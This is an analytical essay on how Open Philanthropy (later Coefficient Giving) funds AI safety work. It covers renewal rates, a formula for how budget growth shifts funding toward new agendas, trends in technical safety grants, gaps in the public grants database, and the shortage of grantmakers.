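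The 55% describes past grants of every kind, including some with nothing to renew, such as $11.1 million for a California ballot initiative on pandemic prevention, so it isn't a renewal rate. A project might also continue with a smaller grant if its first $1 million cleared the bar but its second didn't.

The 55% figure also depends heavily on a few large grants. Haydn Belfield, who commented on the announcement, counted 142 longtermist grants worth about $235 million over roughly the same period, and the ten largest made up more than half of the money. One policy grant, $38.9 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was about 17% of the total, so the overall share would change by about 17 percentage points depending on whether that grant cleared the bar. The 55% is therefore weak evidence about the typical alignment group.

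Money was the main reason for the change. Karnofsky said the new bar didn't mean that 45% of the past grants were bad, and an agenda could fall below it without any disappointing results. Opinions about research still helped decide which grants ranked lowest. But Open Philanthropy didn't publish the tiers with the announcement, so outsiders couldn't see whether some alignment agendas did worse than others. The leaders of Rethink Priorities and Lightcone offered to have their own tiers made public.

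Karnofsky also expected total longtermist funding to stay flat or rise, because there were many more good opportunities that nobody else was funding. If 45% of the existing funding had ended as grants expired and the total had stayed the same, that money could have gone to new grantees or to expanding the remaining grantees' work. So even the clearest case of a funder tightening its standards was partly a plan to fund more new work.

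### How fast renewals can change the mix

A short calculation shows how much depends on the size of the budget. Suppose grants last *T* years and expire evenly, so that 1/*T* of the old spending comes due each year. The funder renews a fraction *r* of it at the same size, and its total budget grows by a fraction *g*. Next year, the old agendas' share of spending is

[1 − (1 − *r*)/*T*] / (1 + *g*).

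The top of the formula is the old spending that survives, and the bottom is the new budget.

| Grant length | Expiring money renewed | Budget growth | Old agendas' share next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 55% | None | 77.5% |
| 3 years | 55% | None | 85% |
| 2 years | None | None | 50% |
| Any | All | 29% | 77.5% |
| Any | All | 150% | 40% |
| 2 years | 55% | 150% | 31% |

The first row uses Karnofsky's 55% as if it were a renewal rate. At that rate, a funder with two-year grants would decline to renew 45% of the money up for renewal, yet 77.5% of its spending would still go to old agendas a year later. It could reach the same share by renewing everything and increasing its budget by 29%.

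The 150% row corresponds to a rise from $400 million to $1 billion, roughly the figures for Coefficient Giving's AI grants in 2025 and 2026. Even if Coefficient Giving renewed every grant at the same size, the old agendas' share would fall to 40%. With a flat budget and two-year grants, their share would stay above 40% even if the funder refused every renewal for a year.

However, those two budget figures aren't directly comparable. The first is Manifund's count of public grants, while the second is the amount Coefficient Giving's staff expected to move from Good Ventures, which may include unpublished grants. Both also count a multi-year grant in full when the funder awards it, whereas the formula is based on what groups spend each year. The 40% illustrates what rapid growth can do and shouldn't be used as an estimate for 2026.

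It also assumes that renewed grants stay the same size. If a funder with two-year grants doubled every grant that came due, the old grantees would get 60% of the $1 billion, with $200 million from grants still running and $400 million from renewals. Coefficient Giving has made some very large renewals. Its latest commitment to Redwood works out to more than $35 million a year, about five times the yearly rate of its August 2022 grant.

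Growth in total funding also affects existing work differently than refusing renewals does. When growth alone cuts an agenda's share of funding from 100% to 40%, the agenda loses no money and need not lose any staff. The field gets new research sooner, but researchers on a disappointing agenda can stay where they are, so little of this growth counts as reallocation unless the new groups hire them away.

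### Technical research after the new bar

Grants for technical safety research are a better test than the whole longtermist budget. *Brief analysis of OP technical AI safety funding* sorted the grants in Open Philanthropy's public database by research area in late 2024. It put evaluations, which test what AI systems can do, in a separate category. Funding for other technical safety research came to $62.1 million in 2022 and $43.4 million in 2023, and the analysis projected $10.8 million for 2024. Evaluations made up 68% of the $28 million in 2024 grants it had found so far.

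Some of this fall is probably due to how the database dates grants, rather than to the funder abandoning its older agendas as their grants expired. The database records all of Redwood's $10.7 million in August 2022, although the money was for 18 months. Spread evenly over that period, it comes to about $3 million in 2022, $7.1 million in 2023 and $0.6 million in 2024. The database also lists a $14.5 million batch of alignment projects on deep learning in April 2022. If the analysis included both, they made up about 40% of its 2022 figure.

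The analysis took a few hours and mostly classified grants by their titles, so its estimate of the fall is uncertain. Open Philanthropy later said it had committed roughly $50 million to technical research in 2024, including about $25 million that its technical team spent on benchmarks for AI agents. That leaves about $25 million for other work, more than twice the projection. The categories may differ, but on these numbers the fall since 2022 would be about 60%, not the 83% in the outside analysis.

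The growth in evaluations grants is easier to trace because most of them came from a call for proposals on benchmarks. The most visible change of direction in these years therefore came mainly through a call rather than through renewal decisions. Some of the winners may have had earlier grants from Open Philanthropy, but the new money was for work the call had described.

Open Philanthropy blamed its low spending on other technical research on difficulty in hiring senior staff and "disappointment with the returns to our past technical AI safety spending". The second reason is the closest it has come in public to saying that research results changed its funding. However, it didn't name an agenda or a grantee, or say whether its disappointment led to refused renewals, smaller renewals or fewer new grants, any of which would have lowered the total.

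Open Philanthropy later concluded that it had spent too slowly and hadn't noticed soon enough that better AI systems were making technical research more useful. A funder that had acted on its disappointment at every renewal might therefore have cut work it would soon want to fund again.

A shortage of staff could explain much of the slow spending, even if priorities had not changed. Ajeya Cotra began making grants in November 2022, the month of the pause, and was for a time the only person at Open Philanthropy who focused mainly on technical research. Peter Favaloro, who took over the work in late 2024, said that a shortage of grantmakers had held it back too much. He also said that when his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to fund. If so, extra staff would have had to help create projects as well as choose between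 them.

### What the grants database can show

Counting every technical safety grant from 2021 to 2025, split into general support and project grants, would help test the claim about renewals, but the public database doesn't contain enough information to do this directly. DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants*, a copy of the downloadable file, lists each grant's title, organization, focus area, amount and date, but not how long it lasts, what the money may be spent on, or whether it renews an earlier grant.

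Grant titles often show how the money is restricted. Ten consecutive grants from July to October 2024 in Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* divide as follows.

| Type | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| General support | 2 | $5.8m |
| Named projects | 8 | $5.3m |

General support makes up a fifth of the grants but slightly more than half of the money, because one policy group, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, received $5.1 million. The other general support grant also went to a policy group, so all the technical money in this batch was for named projects, nearly three quarters of it for benchmarks. These months fell in the middle of the benchmark programme and aren't typical of the whole period. A count for 2021 and 2022 would look very different, because Redwood alone received $20.1 million of general support in those years.

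A grant's length is stated only in the text of its notice, if at all. Of ten recent notices from Open Philanthropy, covering AI and several other causes, six give a term of two years, one is for an exit grant of about a year, and three give no term. A later funding call on AI governance from Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, said grants would typically last one to two years. Two years is therefore a reasonable value for *T* in the formula, though long grants to large organizations would raise it.

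Even a simple renewal is hard to interpret if the length of either grant is unknown. In November 2022, Northeastern University received $562,128 for research on interpreting language models. Open Philanthropy's *AI Standards Lab AI Standards and Risk Management Frameworks* shows a later grant of $1,095,017 over two years for David Bau's work on the same subject. The total nearly doubled, but if the first grant lasted one year, the yearly amount fell slightly, from about $562,000 to $548,000.

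Revised amounts also make grants harder to count. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI* notice gives a revised figure of $2,160,000 for general support in April 2024, while Longterm Wiki (2026) lists a FAR.AI grant from the same month as $1,800,000 for field-building. These could be two grants, or one grant before and after a revision, so someone counting could miss a grant, count the same money twice or put it in the wrong category. Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research* entry, for a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, also notes a revised amount.

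Open Philanthropy has also filed similar grants under different categories. It put FAR.AI's December 2022 general support grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", but the April 2024 grant under building capacity to address global catastrophic risks. The outside analysis of technical funding covered only the first category, so it probably missed the 2024 grant and may have missed others like it.

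Open Philanthropy's grants database leaves out some grants because of concerns about safety, impact or privacy, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Open Philanthropy Project*. It also generally excludes grants that Open Philanthropy recommends to donors other than Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy has called the database an "increasingly inaccurate picture" of its work. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed across all causes in 2024, and an organization that disappears from the database may have found support from one of them.

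A reliable count would require reading hundreds of grant notices, matching each grantee's awards over time and asking the funder about the gaps. It would also require a rule for when a second grant to the same university counts as a renewal, since that grant may fund a different professor's unrelated work.

### New organizations and the shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient Giving's plans for 2026 give more weight to new organizations. It directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). Berger wanted it to grow again and to do more to fill gaps itself, without waiting for applications.

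Muehlhauser said in May 2026 that the AI teams fund proposals that come to them and renew past grants, trying especially to expand the best performers. Staff also identify things the field lacks, look for people who could lead work on them, and help those people start organizations. Examples of such gaps were a credible public scorecard of AI companies and better technology for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

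He said the teams had shifted more attention to creating grantees because they expected powerful AI sooner and hadn't received good applications for many of the gaps. They had closed a call for proposals to make time for this, although they would have preferred enough staff to do both. He didn't say how much money went through each route, so the formula can't show whether renewals or new grants mattered more.

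Creating organizations is slow, so the plan depends on hiring more grantmakers. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly over $100 million. At $30 million each, moving an extra $600 million a year would take 20 more grantmakers, and at $100 million it would take six. His estimates come from a recruitment post and are probably optimistic for grantmakers who spend most of their time looking for founders. Coefficient Giving had extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

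Scott Alexander, the commenter puzzled by the shortage of grantmakers, thought the money could be used more quickly. He believed Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each do something useful with another $10 million. Almost all had received money from Coefficient Giving, most within the previous year, so his suggestion amounts to making existing grants larger. For Palisade, $10 million would be about six times its 2024 general support grant.

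Muehlhauser declined to discuss the five groups individually. He gave several reasons for funding gaps, including the queue for renewals, and said he also knew things that made him less enthusiastic about some of the groups the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported.

Alexander's suggestion would probably distribute money faster, since a short investigation can be enough for a well-known group. But the five groups together would use only $50 million of a $1 billion budget, and giving them more wouldn't necessarily produce the organizations that Coefficient Giving thought were missing. Muehlhauser's approach could change the field more if his staff are right about the gaps and can find founders. It also makes the field more dependent on one funder's ideas about what research should exist.

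An established organization can also fill gaps itself. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, set up a technical governance division and support at least 20 fellows annually. The announcement gives goals for 2028 but no grant terms, so it isn't evidence of a multi-year commitment. A funder would record money for the new division as going to an existing grantee, even though the work is new.

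Some new grantees are hidden in the same way. According to its *Grantmaking* page, FAR.AI used a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy to fund academics and independent researchers, including one trying to explain the decisions of superhuman chess and Go systems. Open Philanthropy could support these researchers through FAR.AI without investigating each one, but FAR.AI was short of evaluators too. It considered only people nominated by experts with a strong track record, so newcomers unknown to those experts still couldn't apply.
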